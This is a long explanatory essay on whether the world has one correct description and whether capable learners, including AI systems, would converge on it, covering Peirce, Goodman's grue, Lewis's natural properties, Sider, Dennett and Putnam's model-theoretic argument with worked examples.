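# Whether the world has one correct description, and whether capable AI systems would converge on it

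## What the question asks

Philosophers have long asked whether there is one right way to divide the world into objects, properties and relations, or several, or none. The question now has practical importance for artificial intelligence (AI). A machine-learning system forms its own internal picture of whatever produced its training data, and nobody gives it a list of what the picture should contain. If all capable systems formed the same accurate picture, people could hope to work out what a system's internal states stand for and to write its goals in terms that keep their meaning. If the pictures differ, a goal like "keep people healthy" might refer to one thing in its author's picture of the world and something else in the machine's.

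That hope rests on three claims. The existence claim is that the world has a single correct description. The convergence claim is that sufficiently capable learners, human or artificial, would arrive at it. The goal claim is that people could fix an AI's goals by reference to it. None of these claims entails the next, though it is easy to assume otherwise.

### Why the claims come apart

Even if the world has one correct description, parts of it may be impossible for anyone to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) gives the example of whether Socrates sneezed in his sleep on the night before he took the hemlock. A realist holds that he either did or didn't, though nobody can find out which.

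Evidence for the main outline of cosmology can disappear, just as evidence of a single sneeze can. Krauss and Scherrer (2007), in *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology*, worked out what astronomers could see after about the lifetime of the longest-lived stars. The Big Bang theory rests on the recession of distant galaxies, the microwave background radiation and the abundances of the elements, and by then all of that evidence will have disappeared. No observation or experiment would let even astronomers far cleverer than anyone alive now infer that the universe is expanding or that it began hot. They could still work out a finite age for their own galaxy, but they would take the universe around it to be static, much as cosmologists did at the start of the twentieth century.

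They would also agree with one another, because they would all have the same limited data and make the same mistakes. A similar worry applies to neural networks. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that when several models learn from the same data, the stronger ones may resemble each other only because they have all become better at picking up the quirks of that dataset. Resemblance between models trained on different data is better evidence that they have picked up something outside the data, and resemblance between a model trained on pictures and one trained on text is better still.

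Learners with different data can still share a bias, though. Two surveyors who measure a field on different days, with tapes from the same misprinted batch, will agree on the wrong length. In machine learning, the shared bias might come from a training method that favours certain solutions whatever the data. Learners could also all settle on one of several equally good descriptions, as nearly every country settled on Greenwich for the prime meridian. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, conjecture that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They treat this as two steps, first that all good networks represent the world alike, and second that what the networks share reflects the world.

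Now suppose that learners do converge on the correct description. Their goals may still differ. Two chess players see the same board, know the same rules and could in principle agree about where every line of play leads. One of them wants White to win and the other wants Black to win. A survey of AI agent systems, *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), contains the same point from the engineering side, where an "ontology" is a formal scheme of the kinds of thing a piece of software deals with. Such a scheme can make goals and constraints explicit enough to check, but it can't decide which values a system should adopt. (The survey asserts this in passing and doesn't argue for it.)

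The chess example doesn't refute the goal claim, which has two possible meanings. It can mean that a correct description would settle what a goal refers to. The example is consistent with this, since both players' goals refer to the board. The claim can also mean that the correct description includes facts about what is good, from which an AI could take its goals. Someone who believes in such facts will reply that they were unlikely to be found in chess.

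If an agent replaces its model of the world as it learns, its old goal may have no clear meaning in the new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. But a goal may require much less than the whole correct description. A machine that has to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees must share its owner's concept of temperature, though the two don't have to agree about quarks. So people might succeed in specifying some goals even if the existence claim is false.

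### Models that predict the same things

In philosophy, an ontology is the set of kinds of objects, properties and variables that a theory, mind or model uses to describe the world. De Blanc uses "ontology" and "model" interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish them. The ontology is the vocabulary, and a model uses it to describe how observations arise, in enough detail to give each possible observation a probability. Most models include latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that explain the observations.

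Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag and tosses it twice. Alice thinks the bag holds two kinds of coin in equal numbers, one that lands heads nine times in ten and one that lands heads one time in ten. The kind of coin is a latent variable in her model, because she sees only the tosses. She gives two heads a probability of ½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.41. She gives two tails the same probability, and each mixed result 0.09.

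Bob thinks all the coins are alike. In his model the first toss is fair, and the second, for whatever reason, repeats the first with probability 0.82. This gives ½ × 0.82 = 0.41 for two heads and ½ × 0.18 = 0.09 for a head followed by a tail. Likewise, two tails has probability 0.41 and a tail followed by a head has probability 0.09. So Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every possible result of two tosses, but they disagree about what is in the bag.

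Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, a mathematical paper about when one agent's concepts translate into another's, write this kind of agreement as

P[X = x | Mᴬ] = P[X = x | Mᴮ] for every x,

where X stands for the observations, and Mᴬ and Mᴮ for the two agents' models. When X covers everything that anyone can observe, the models are observationally equivalent. Wentworth and Lorell trace the difficulty to the philosopher W. V. Quine: models can make exactly the same testable predictions with radically different structures inside.

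Whether observations can distinguish Alice's model from Bob's depends on what X includes. Suppose it includes a third toss, and each toss in Bob's model depends only on the one before it. Alice's model then gives three heads a probability of 0.365, while Bob's gives about 0.336, so enough trials would distinguish the two models.

### One description or two

Two descriptions can differ without disagreeing. For example, a point on a flat sheet of paper might have Cartesian coordinates (3, 4), which means it is three units across and four up. In polar coordinates, the same point is five units from the origin at an angle of about 53 degrees. The formulas x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ convert either description into the other without losing information. (The angle has no definite value at the origin, but this is only a quirk of polar notation.) The two descriptions are notational variants, so there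 is no fact about whether the point is really Cartesian or really polar.

If every change of coordinates produced a new description, the claim that one correct description exists would be trivially false. Descriptions that differ only by this kind of translation therefore have to count as the same description.

Alice and Bob aren't in this position. She believes in two kinds of coin and he believes in one, and no formula converts his variables into hers. Even after two heads, Alice leaves a chance of about 1 in 80 that the coin is the kind that usually lands tails, so the tosses don't determine her latent variable. While a third toss is possible, it is natural to call their theories rivals, since they posit different things and at most one of them is right about the bag. Philosophers disagree about whether this is still right when no possible observation could distinguish the two theories.

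### What learners could agree on

The statement that two learners "agree" can mean several things. Alice and Bob, confined to two tosses, agree on predictions and on little else.

Learners can also agree on how things relate to one another, regardless of what the things are. For example, a wiring diagram without labels fits every circuit with the same connections. Researchers commonly compare neural networks at this level. In machine learning, a representation is the vector of numbers a network uses to encode an input. Huh and colleagues define it as a function f that assigns such a vector to each input, and they compare two networks by their kernels, K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩. The kernel is the inner product of the vectors for two inputs, and it measures how similarly the network represents them. Rotating all of a network's vectors together changes their numbers but not the kernel, so this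 test counts the rotated network as the same network in new coordinates. The AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky described the method to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities", and what it measures is usually called representational alignment.

Agreement on concepts is more demanding. It requires learners to use the same latent variables, or variables that translate into each other as Celsius does into Fahrenheit. People seem to share many concepts in this sense. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the candidate meanings almost completely before they hear the word. This is decent evidence that humans share concepts, but much weaker evidence that the concepts come from the world, because babies also share a brain design.

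A learner also has values, which are the outcomes it wants or how it ranks them. The chess players differ only in their values. Conversely, a doctor and a herbalist may both want a patient to recover but disagree completely about what is wrong with him.

### Peirce and the final opinion

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), defined truth in terms of agreement. He began with a rule about meaning, that our conception of a thing is our conception of all its effects that might conceivably have practical bearings. He applied the rule to truth by asking how true beliefs differ from false ones in practice, and answered that investigators eventually agree on the true ones. He therefore defined truth as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and the real as whatever that opinion represents.

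Peirce's example was the speed of light. One person measures it by studying the transits of Venus, another by studying the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others by the laboratory methods of Fizeau or Foucault. Their results may differ at first, but they move towards the same value as each person improves their method. Peirce expected all scientific research to converge like this, no matter how opposed people's views are when they begin.

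Peirce considered two objections. The first was that people might be perverse enough to put off agreement indefinitely, or even to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts. He granted this but replied that the true opinion would still be the one that a later race of inquirers would reach if they went on long enough. The second was that some facts, such as the contents of vanished books, seem lost for good. He thought it unphilosophical to suppose that any clear question would stay unsolved if investigation went far enough, since not long before he wrote, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of.

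Krauss and Scherrer's astronomers are a hard case for that reply. Peirce could say that people of the present era also count among "all who investigate". But if the calculation about what the later astronomers can observe is right, further investigation would not be enough for them.

Scholars still dispute how strongly to read Peirce. He could mean that reality causes inquirers to agree, or that being real consists in their agreement. Klemick, in *Constitution, Causation, and the Final Opinion*, argues that Peirce held both views, and could do so because he thought that calling one thing the cause of another only reports a regularity and explains nothing. Other commentators, including Cheryl Misak and Christopher Hookway, read the 1878 definition more modestly, as an account of what to expect from a true belief. Klemick also notes that Peirce later regretted the word "will" and preferred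 to say where sufficient inquiry *would* lead, whether or not anyone carries it out.

On the strong reading, the existence claim can't be true while the convergence claim is false, because a correct description that inquiry would never reach is a contradiction in terms. Agreement among an actual group of learners still doesn't guarantee truth, because Peirce's final opinion lies at the end of an inquiry with no time limit, and no one can check that they have reached it.

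Peirce's rule about meaning also applies to Alice and Bob. He thought that whether to call a force an acceleration or the cause of an acceleration was a matter of language, like the difference between "Il fait froid" and "It is cold". He also thought that if a diamond formed inside a cushion of cotton and burned up before anything touched it, it would not be false to say it had been soft, because what would have happened in circumstances that never arose is not a question of fact. By that standard, if nobody ever makes the third toss, Alice and Bob differ only in language.

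### Positions on the existence claim

Metaphysical realism is the view that the world has a definite structure independent of minds and, on some definitions, that one description matches it best. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on challenges to metaphysical realism requires only independence from minds. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam rejected the claim that one description is best, but according to Ben-Menahem in *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, he continued to hold that truth under a description is objective.

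Structural realism is the view that science gets the relations in the world right, even where it is wrong about the things related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* credits James Ladyman with distinguishing an epistemic form from an ontic one in 1998. In the epistemic form, we can know the pattern of relations in the unobservable world but not the things that stand in them. Votsis's *How not to be a Realist* describes this as knowing that world only "up-to-isomorphism". In the ontic form, relations are what is basic in the world itself.

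Pluralism is the view that several descriptions are equally correct and cannot be reduced to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) compares them to maps: what a cartographer includes depends on what the map is for, and a road map and a geological map of the same county can both be accurate.

Conventionalists hold that, in at least some cases, people decide which framework to use rather than discover which is correct. Rudolf Carnap, for instance, proposed replacing the thesis that the external world is real with a practical decision to use a language of observable things.

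Instrumentalism is the view that theories are tools for predicting observations. In its traditional form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, statements about unobservable things cannot be true or false if taken literally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* gives an early example of the contrast with realism. Cardinal Bellarmine was willing to treat Copernicus's sun-centred system as a useful tool that matched observations, while Galileo maintained that the planets really go round the sun.

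## Whether some concepts fit the world better than others

If the world has one correct description, some vocabulary must be the right one for it. Evidence can lead people to drop a word, as chemists dropped "phlogiston" once the theory behind it failed, but it doesn't always determine which vocabulary to use. Two people can agree about everything that anyone has observed, describe it in different words, and make opposite predictions as a result.

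### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented word, "grue", in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before 2030. Any other future date would work as well. An object doesn't have to change colour to be grue.

Suppose someone examines a thousand emeralds, finds that each is green, and concludes that all emeralds are green. The lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* trace the appeal of this reasoning to the principle that instances of a generalisation confirm it. But all thousand emeralds are also grue, so by the same principle they confirm "all emeralds are grue". The first new emerald that a miner digs up in 2030 will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue.

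Probability theory doesn't break the tie. Both generalisations imply that the thousand emeralds would look exactly as they did, so if E stands for that evidence, Bayes' rule gives

P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = P(all green) / P(all grue).

Observing a thousand green emeralds doesn't change the odds between "all emeralds are green" and a rival hypothesis that predicts the same observations. Anyone who ends up confident that all emeralds are green must therefore have favoured that hypothesis from the start.

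Most people first object that grue is an absurdly complicated concept, with a date and an "or" in its definition. Goodman replied by defining a partner concept, bleen. An object is bleen if it is blue and somebody examines it before 2030, or if it is green and nobody examines it before then.

| | Examined before 2030 | Not examined before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Green things | grue | bleen |
| Blue things | bleen | grue |

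People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a definition to learn "green". For them, an object is green if it is grue and examined before 2030, or bleen and not examined before then. This definition is as long as our definition of grue and includes the same date. So in this sense, a concept is complicated only relative to a particular language.

People can tell whether an emerald is green by looking at it, but to tell whether it is grue they also need to know the date. This difference is real, but it depends on how human eyes work. Evolution may have fitted those eyes to the world, but it did so in the past, and the past fits both hypotheses equally well.

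Goodman concluded that we should project "green" into the future because it is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it to make successful predictions. On this view, a learner with a different history of word use could rightly draw different conclusions from the same emeralds.

### Lewis's natural properties

Many philosophers think this gives up too much, because emeralds really do have something in common that grue things lack. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, the American philosopher David Lewis (1983) worked out what that claim would involve. He counted any class of things as a property, so being grue is a property, and so is belonging to Fred. As he put it, "Properties carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well." On that definition, sharing properties is no sign of similarity. An electron and a cow share infinitely many properties, such as being an electron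 or a cow, and being an electron, a cow or a thing weighing a kilogram. Two electrons also share infinitely many, so counting shared properties can't show that they are more alike than an electron and a cow.

He therefore proposed that a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause. A complete list of them would be only just long enough to describe the world fully. Naturalness comes in degrees. An electron's charge might be perfectly natural, while being metallic is less natural and being grue is far less so.

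Lewis needed this distinction for, among other things, his theory of laws of nature. He thought that a law is a regularity that belongs to the system of truths that best combines simplicity with informative content. But for any theory S, however long, we can invent a predicate F that applies to exactly the things in worlds where S is true. S then shrinks to the single axiom ∀x Fx, "everything is F". Since any theory can be shortened this way, simplicity no longer limits what the best system contains, and it might as well contain every truth. Every coincidental regularity would then be a law. Lewis's remedy was to let the axioms mention only perfectly natural properties, which rules out F.

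He also used naturalness to explain what makes one thing a duplicate of another and, in a proposal now known as reference magnetism, to help explain what words refer to. His case for natural properties is mostly that they do so much work. It requires an objective difference between natural properties and the rest, which he was willing to accept without any further analysis. (The alternative was to adopt the Australian philosopher David Armstrong's theory of universals, on which things that share a natural property literally have a constituent in common.)

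A learner can't work out from any of this which properties are natural. Lewis thought that physicists discover natural properties together with the laws. For example, they posited the "colours" of quarks because they couldn't find a satisfactory system of laws without them. But a law counts as simple only when written in natural terms, and physicists who grew up using "grue" would judge simplicity in their own terms. Lewis could insist that they would be wrong, but they would have no independent way to check.

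His view makes a fairly clear prediction about learners whose senses differ from ours. He doubted that colours are fundamental properties, so a physicist with no eyes, or with eyes that detect ultraviolet, might never form the concept of green and still miss nothing basic. But if charge is perfectly natural, a physicist without the concept of charge would have an incomplete physics.

### Structure beyond predicates

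In Lewis's theory, naturalness belongs to properties and relations. The American philosopher Theodore Sider, in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), extended the idea to every part of language. He imagines a universe full of fluid, red on one side of a plane and blue on the other. Its observers ignore that boundary and divide the universe along a diagonal, calling everything to the left "bred" and everything to the right "rue". Their statements are true, because the bred regions really are bred. But Sider thinks they are missing something, because a fully successful description must also use concepts that match the world's structure.

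The same test can apply to logical words. Sider defines "there schmexists an F" to mean that some sentence in his book contains a predicate for being an F. By this definition, dragons schmexist if the book mentions them. Sider thinks "there schmexists" differs from "there exists" in the same way that grue differs from green, and that this difference is also in the world. In his view, the fundamental concepts include some from physics, logic and mathematics, but not necessity or tense. He can then say that metaphysicians who argue about what "really" exists can be arguing about which concepts are fundamental. But his account relies on a notion of structure that he takes as basic and doesn't define.

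A quantifier, such as "there exists", is much harder to test for naturalness than a predicate like "green", because two green things look alike and nothing similar applies to "there exists". *Reading the Book of the World*, a 2015 critique of Sider, supports this point with a result of Quine's. Ordinary logic expresses "some dog barks" with a quantifier and a variable: there is an x such that x is a dog and x barks. Quine found operators that combine predicates directly, making "barking dog" out of "barks" and "dog" and then a complete sentence out of that, with no variables. Either notation works, so the critique concludes that Sider hasn't justified his claim that a quantifier is fundamental. One could reply that the two notations are just variants, like Cartesian and polar coordinates. That reply protects the existence claim but requires giving up Sider's more specific claim that one of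 the two has the right structure.

Goldwater (2014), in *Sider's Third Realm*, objects to the metaphysics instead. Sider denies that logical words stand for entities, but Goldwater argues that Sider's account of structure requires such entities.

Sider expects that learners may start with concepts that don't match the world's structure at all, and that people may need those concepts before they can grasp better ones. So if a learner with unfamiliar senses started with strange concepts, that would be little evidence about which concepts it ought to end up with.

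### Why anyone should use natural concepts

In *Realism and the Absence of Value* (2018), Shamik Dasgupta asked why anyone should prefer to think in terms of natural properties, even if such properties exist. Lewis and Sider need an answer because they also hold that theories ought to use natural properties, as *Realism and the Value of Explanation* (2023) makes explicit.

Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, sets out the challenge using invented terms. "Shmatural" properties stand to natural properties as grue stands to green, and "shmlaws" are simple generalisations about shmatural properties. A realist says that scientists ought to aim for laws, and might add that this is part of what "ought" means. But somebody else could introduce a word "shmought", defined so that scientists shmought to aim for shmlaws. Unless the realist can say what is better about "ought", the preference for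 natural properties looks like an arbitrary choice of words. People may well prefer green because they are used to it or because it suits their purposes, but a realist needs a further reason, since these would make the preference a fact about people. Dasgupta took the problem to suggest, with Goodman, that the world is "a structureless mess onto which we project our own categorizations".

The quickest reply, which Sider develops from remarks by the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, is that this changes the subject. The question was what scientists ought to do, so what they "shmought" to do is irrelevant. Sider thinks this reply is ultimately right but premature. He imagines a society of counter-inductivists who, with every black raven they see, become surer that the next one won't be black. They could say that this is what they mean by "reasonable", so a realist needs more than a definition.

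Sider's fuller reply depends on what makes a question objective. Bars in New Jersey sell a sour apple drink as a "martini". Even if the rules of English settle whether it is one, Sider thinks the question isn't objective, because English speakers could easily have drawn the line elsewhere and described the world just as well. Suppose, by contrast, that Mars contains exactly one atom of lithium, and let "lithium-minus" apply to all lithium except that atom. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium-minus, but the sentence is still objectively true because lithium-minus is such an unnatural property. So a claim fails to be objective only if its truth value changes under some other meaning that would play the same role in the language and is just as natural. If "ought" has a meaning that involves natural properties, then "shmought" is far less natural, and "scientists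 ought to aim for laws" is objective.

This defends naturalness by appealing to naturalness, as Sider knows. He says the realist has to find a position that is plausible by realist standards, not convert Dasgupta. That seems fair as a defence of the existence claim. It helps the convergence claim much less, because a learner who started with the shmatural vocabulary could make the same argument with "shmobjective" in place of "objective", and would find no reason in it to change vocabulary.

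Repeated failure might change the mind of a learner that uses grue. Sider suggests that people ought to aim for laws because the actual world contains many simple generalisations in natural terms, so the aim tends to succeed. If emeralds stay green, a learner that expects blue ones in 2030 will be wrong. It could then redefine grue with the date 2040, and the new hypothesis would again fit all the evidence. But its predictions would keep failing, and if its survival depended on them, it probably wouldn't last. This is a decent reason to expect that the learners we meet won't use grue. However, it assumes that the world will carry on as speakers of "green" expect, so it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already expect that.

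### Languages with alien structure

Even if one vocabulary is best, humans may be unable to use it. In *Alien Structure*, Matti Eklund (2024) argues that there could be languages structured differently from any human language, and that one of them might describe reality best. His handout *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024) calls one language alien relative to another if it has kinds of resources the other lacks, such as an extra grammatical category or way of combining expressions. English is alien in this sense relative to a toy language that can only combine whole sentences using "and", "or" and "not", since that language can't express "some" or "all". Missing words alone wouldn't make a language alien to English, because English can always borrow or invent them.

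It is hard to give an example, in English, of a language that is alien relative to English. In IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund considers a language invented by Jorge Luis Borges that has a verb, "to moon", but no noun for the moon. He doesn't think this is strange enough, because English has verbs too. Mahant (2025), in a review of Eklund's book, separates the alien from the merely unfamiliar, which a mature science could eventually make familiar.

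Eklund argues only that alien structure is possible, which a realist can easily accept. Sider already holds that if reality has a certain structure, people can refer to it and theorise about it before they can explain it in terms they understand. If reality did have alien structure, the existence claim would be true, but a learner with a different kind of mind might reach the correct description while humans could not. Eklund also considers the possibility that human and alien languages describe the world equally well, which would threaten the existence claim.

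### Kinds, mechanisms and purposes

Outside fundamental physics, few useful concepts are perfectly natural in Lewis's sense. *Conceptual evaluation* argues that a ranking of properties couldn't tell us which concepts are worth having, partly because people look for concepts that help explain things that clearly need explaining. Several philosophers have tried to say what makes a category like "robin" or "gold" a natural kind, a grouping that supports reliable predictions, without requiring a single best vocabulary for everything.

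The philosopher Richard Boyd, in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991), treated kinds as clusters of properties that some mechanism holds together. Robins tend to share a size, a song and a way of nesting because they interbreed, have common ancestors and face similar conditions. A learner with sonar instead of eyes could find robins by their song, since the mechanism connects the song to their other properties. No single property is essential, so a robin that can't sing is still a robin, and some cases may have no definite answer. Grue emeralds are not a kind on this account, because no known mechanism connects an emerald's colour with the date when someone digs it up. Goodman could reply that what counts as a mechanism depends on whose vocabulary we use. Boyd also thought that which clusters count as kinds depends partly on what a discipline needs to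 explain, and a learner who only cared about the planet's orbit would have no reason to look for robins.

The British philosopher John Dupré gave purposes a much larger role. In *Natural Kinds and Biological Taxa* (1981), he pointed out that botanists put onions and garlic in the lily family, though no cook or florist would call an onion a lily. He saw no reason to think that the botanists were right and everybody else wrong. His view, which he called promiscuous realism, is that the world contains many real similarities and that people with different interests pick out different ones. It predicts that learners with different interests will sort things into different kinds, and that none of them need be mistaken.

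Botanists have since moved the onions and garlic in his example to the amaryllis family, because DNA comparisons changed their view of how the plants are related. So even if the choice to classify by ancestry reflects an interest, the resulting classification depends on the plants. Cooks and botanists also agree more than the example suggests. Onions, garlic and leeks belong to one genus, *Allium*, and they taste alike because they make similar sulphur compounds. A robot with no sense of taste but an interest in plant chemistry would also have good reason to group them.

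### Patterns that allow compression

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Real Patterns* (1991), offered a test that doesn't mention anyone's purposes. A pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has found that description.

His example is a picture of 900 dots, in alternating black and white blocks. A complete list takes 900 bits, one for each dot, but "blocks of ten, starting with black" is much shorter. Dennett then printed the picture with different amounts of random noise, from 1 to 50 per cent. If each dot has a probability p of being the wrong colour, recording the errors takes about

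900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

At 1 per cent noise this comes to about 73 bits, at 10 per cent to 422 and at 25 per cent to 730. These figures leave out the few extra bits for describing the blocks. The pattern is real in all three cases, though less useful each time. At 50 per cent the errors alone take 900 bits, so the blocks save nothing and no pattern is left. (The length of a description depends on the language, so a language built around grue could give different results.)

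Patterns like this can exist at a larger scale than the world's basic parts. Dennett's example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be after 400 steps without working out every cell, if nothing gets in its way. A learner with unlimited computing power wouldn't need the concept. In an earlier essay, *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagined Martians who predict human behaviour by calculating the physics of every particle. He thought they would be missing something real if they never noticed people's beliefs and desires.

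Dennett also accepted that the same data can contain more than one real pattern. He described two observers who pick out different patterns and treat different parts of the data as noise. Both predict better than chance, but they make different mistakes. One might accept more errors for a simpler description, while the other uses a longer one to avoid them. Dennett thought both could be right, and that there might be no deeper fact about which pattern was the true one.

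## Whether the world fixes what words refer to and which objects exist

A correct description needs the right vocabulary, and its words also have to refer to the right things. Two people might accept the same sentences even though one uses "cat" for cats and the other uses it for cherries. Hilary Putnam argued that a metaphysical realist can't explain what rules this out.

### Swapping the referents

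Suppose the world contains only a cat called Felix, a dog called Rex and a parrot called Polly. Rex chases Felix, Felix chases Polly, and there is no other chasing. Now suppose we change what the names refer to, so that "Felix" refers to Rex, "Rex" to Polly and "Polly" to Felix. We also change what every predicate applies to, so that "is a cat", for example, applies to Rex instead of Felix.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
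|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | Felix | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Polly |
| "Polly" | Polly | Felix |
| "is a cat" | Felix | Rex |
| "is a dog" | Rex | Polly |
| "is a parrot" | Polly | Felix |
| "chases" | Rex and Felix; Felix and Polly | Polly and Rex; Rex and Felix |

"Rex chases Felix" was true and is still true under the new interpretation, because it is now about Polly and Rex, and "chases" now applies to that pair. "Felix is a dog" was false and is still false, because "Felix" now refers to Rex and "is a dog" applies only to Polly.

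Sentences with "some" and "every" also keep their truth values, because these words still range over the same three animals and each animal has exactly one replacement. Take "every dog chases a cat". The only thing that "dog" now applies to is Polly, the only thing that "cat" applies to is Rex, and "chases" applies to Polly and Rex, so the sentence is still true. In general, if π(x) is the object that replaces x, then for any relation word R,

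R applies to (a, b) as usually interpreted if and only if R applies to (π(a), π(b)) as permuted.

Longer sentences are built from short ones with words like "not", "and" and "some", so every sentence keeps its truth value, however many objects there are.

Pointing at Felix doesn't settle what "Felix" refers to. The permutation changes the predicate "points at" along with the rest, so "I am pointing at Felix" also stays true.

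Putnam had a version that covers possible situations as well as the actual one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he defined two properties, being a cat\* and being a mat\*, so that in the actual world cherries are cats\* and trees are mats\*. Yet "a cat is on a mat" and "a cat\* is on a mat\*" have the same truth value in every possible world. So even someone who knew which situations would make each sentence true couldn't infer from this that "cat" refers to cats.

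### From three animals to an ideal theory

In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) asked what could single out the interpretation speakers intend. He considered operational constraints, which come from what people observe and measure, and theoretical constraints, which cover whatever else makes a theory rational to accept, such as simplicity.

Suppose scientists had an ideal theory, much like Peirce's final opinion, that made no false predictions and had every other virtue they want, including consistency. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent theory in first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "and", "some" and "every", has a model. A model is a collection of objects and an assignment of referents that makes every sentence of the theory true. The objects could all be numbers. Putnam takes such a model and replaces the objects that stand in for observable things with the things themselves,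 so that "red" applies to the right apples. The altered model then meets all the operational and theoretical constraints. If nothing else makes an interpretation the intended one, this one is as good as any other, and the ideal theory is true.

Much of this needs no advanced logic, as Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, pointed out. Almost any world can satisfy almost any consistent theory if it contains enough things. Consider the theory that there is one wizard and two ghosts, and that the wizard controls both ghosts. It comes out true of a spoon and two forks if "wizard" applies to the spoon, "ghost" to the forks, and "controls" to the spoon paired with each fork. (The mathematician Max Newman had anticipated the argument in 1928, in a criticism of Bertrand Russell.)

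This is awkward for metaphysical realists, who think that even an ideal theory might be false. They can accept that reference is wildly indeterminate, or insist that one interpretation is right without being able to say what makes it so. According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam didn't believe that reference was indeterminate, and meant the argument to reduce metaphysical realism to absurdity. He wrote, "We interpret our languages or nothing does," and thought that people understand a language by knowing how to verify its sentences. On this view, someone who understands English can say that "cat" refers to cats, and there is no further question about how the word got attached to them.

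Human mathematicians mostly accept the axiom of choice, which says that one can pick a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for picking. It implies, strangely, that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into a ball of a different size. Putnam concluded that if extraterrestrials with equally advanced mathematics rejected the axiom, it would be wrong to say that they had simply made a mistake. He thought there might be some truths that every rational species would eventually accept, but allowed that there might be almost none.

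Putnam later abandoned the model-theoretic argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* quotes him conceding in 2015 that a theory could be ideal as far as anyone can tell and still be false. The notes suggest that he may have changed his mind because of statements about the past, whose truth shouldn't depend on whether anyone can verify them in the future. For example, the best theory available to Krauss and Scherrer's astronomers would wrongly describe the universe as static.

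### "Just more theory"

Many philosophers would answer the 1980 argument by saying that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to say "cat" and cherries mostly don't. Putnam replied that adding this claim to our theory is "just adding more theory". Suppose we add "Rex causes people to use the name 'Rex'" to the theory of the three-animal world. The permutation keeps this sentence true by making "causes" apply to Polly and the use of that name. The causal theory would help only if the word "causes" already had a definite referent, but the theory was supposed to explain how words get definite referents.

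Lewis thought this reply confused conforming to a constraint on reference with making the sentences that state the constraint come out true. An interpretation only has to conform to the constraint. A contract isn't signed just because it contains the sentence "both parties have signed this contract". Similarly, if reference depends on causes, the permuted interpretation is wrong because Polly doesn't cause people to say "Rex", however we reinterpret the word "causes".

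Lewis admitted that this wouldn't win an argument with Putnam, because a sceptic can ask what the words in any answer refer to, then ask the same about every answer after it. But Lewis thought an answer could be correct even if it never satisfied the sceptic, and that its words could have definite referents because of the constraint the answer describes.

The philosopher Michael Resnik found a more technical gap in Putnam's reply, which wrongly assumes that a sentence inside the theory can express any condition an interpretation meets. One such condition is that the interpretation makes every sentence of the theory true, and the logician Alfred Tarski showed that a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic can't define its own truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus in favour of Lewis and Resnik, though Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button have defended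 newer versions of Putnam's argument.

Putnam's reply therefore shows that we can't fix reference just by adding to what we say, but it doesn't show that reference is indeterminate. Lewis accepted the first point and concluded that reference isn't entirely up to us. However, he didn't prove that any particular constraint fixes reference. He thought some constraint must do so mainly because he found Putnam's conclusion impossible to believe.

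Even if Putnam were right, the existence claim could still be true. As Lewis pointed out, there would still be a world with parts that we didn't make up, but words could be matched to those parts in too many ways. Putnam's argument is mainly a problem for the goal claim, because a goal stated in words that could refer to almost anything would specify very little.

### Reference magnetism

Lewis's preferred constraint was that some things are better suited than others to be what words refer to. He credited the idea to G. H. Merrill, who was not a realist but had recommended it to realists. It relies on natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities. On this view, the correct interpretation best balances making people's beliefs true with giving their words natural referents. Philosophers call this reference magnetism, because natural properties seem to attract our words.

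The permuted interpretations do badly by this standard. Even though cherries are a fairly natural group, letting "cat" refer to them would mean that "purrs" has to apply to some odd selection of cherries, and that "is heavier than" has to ignore what the cherries weigh. In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen (1997) calls Lewis's position "anti-nominalism" because it divides classes into natural and arbitrary ones. According to Lewis, Putnam found such talk "spooky" and "medieval-sounding".

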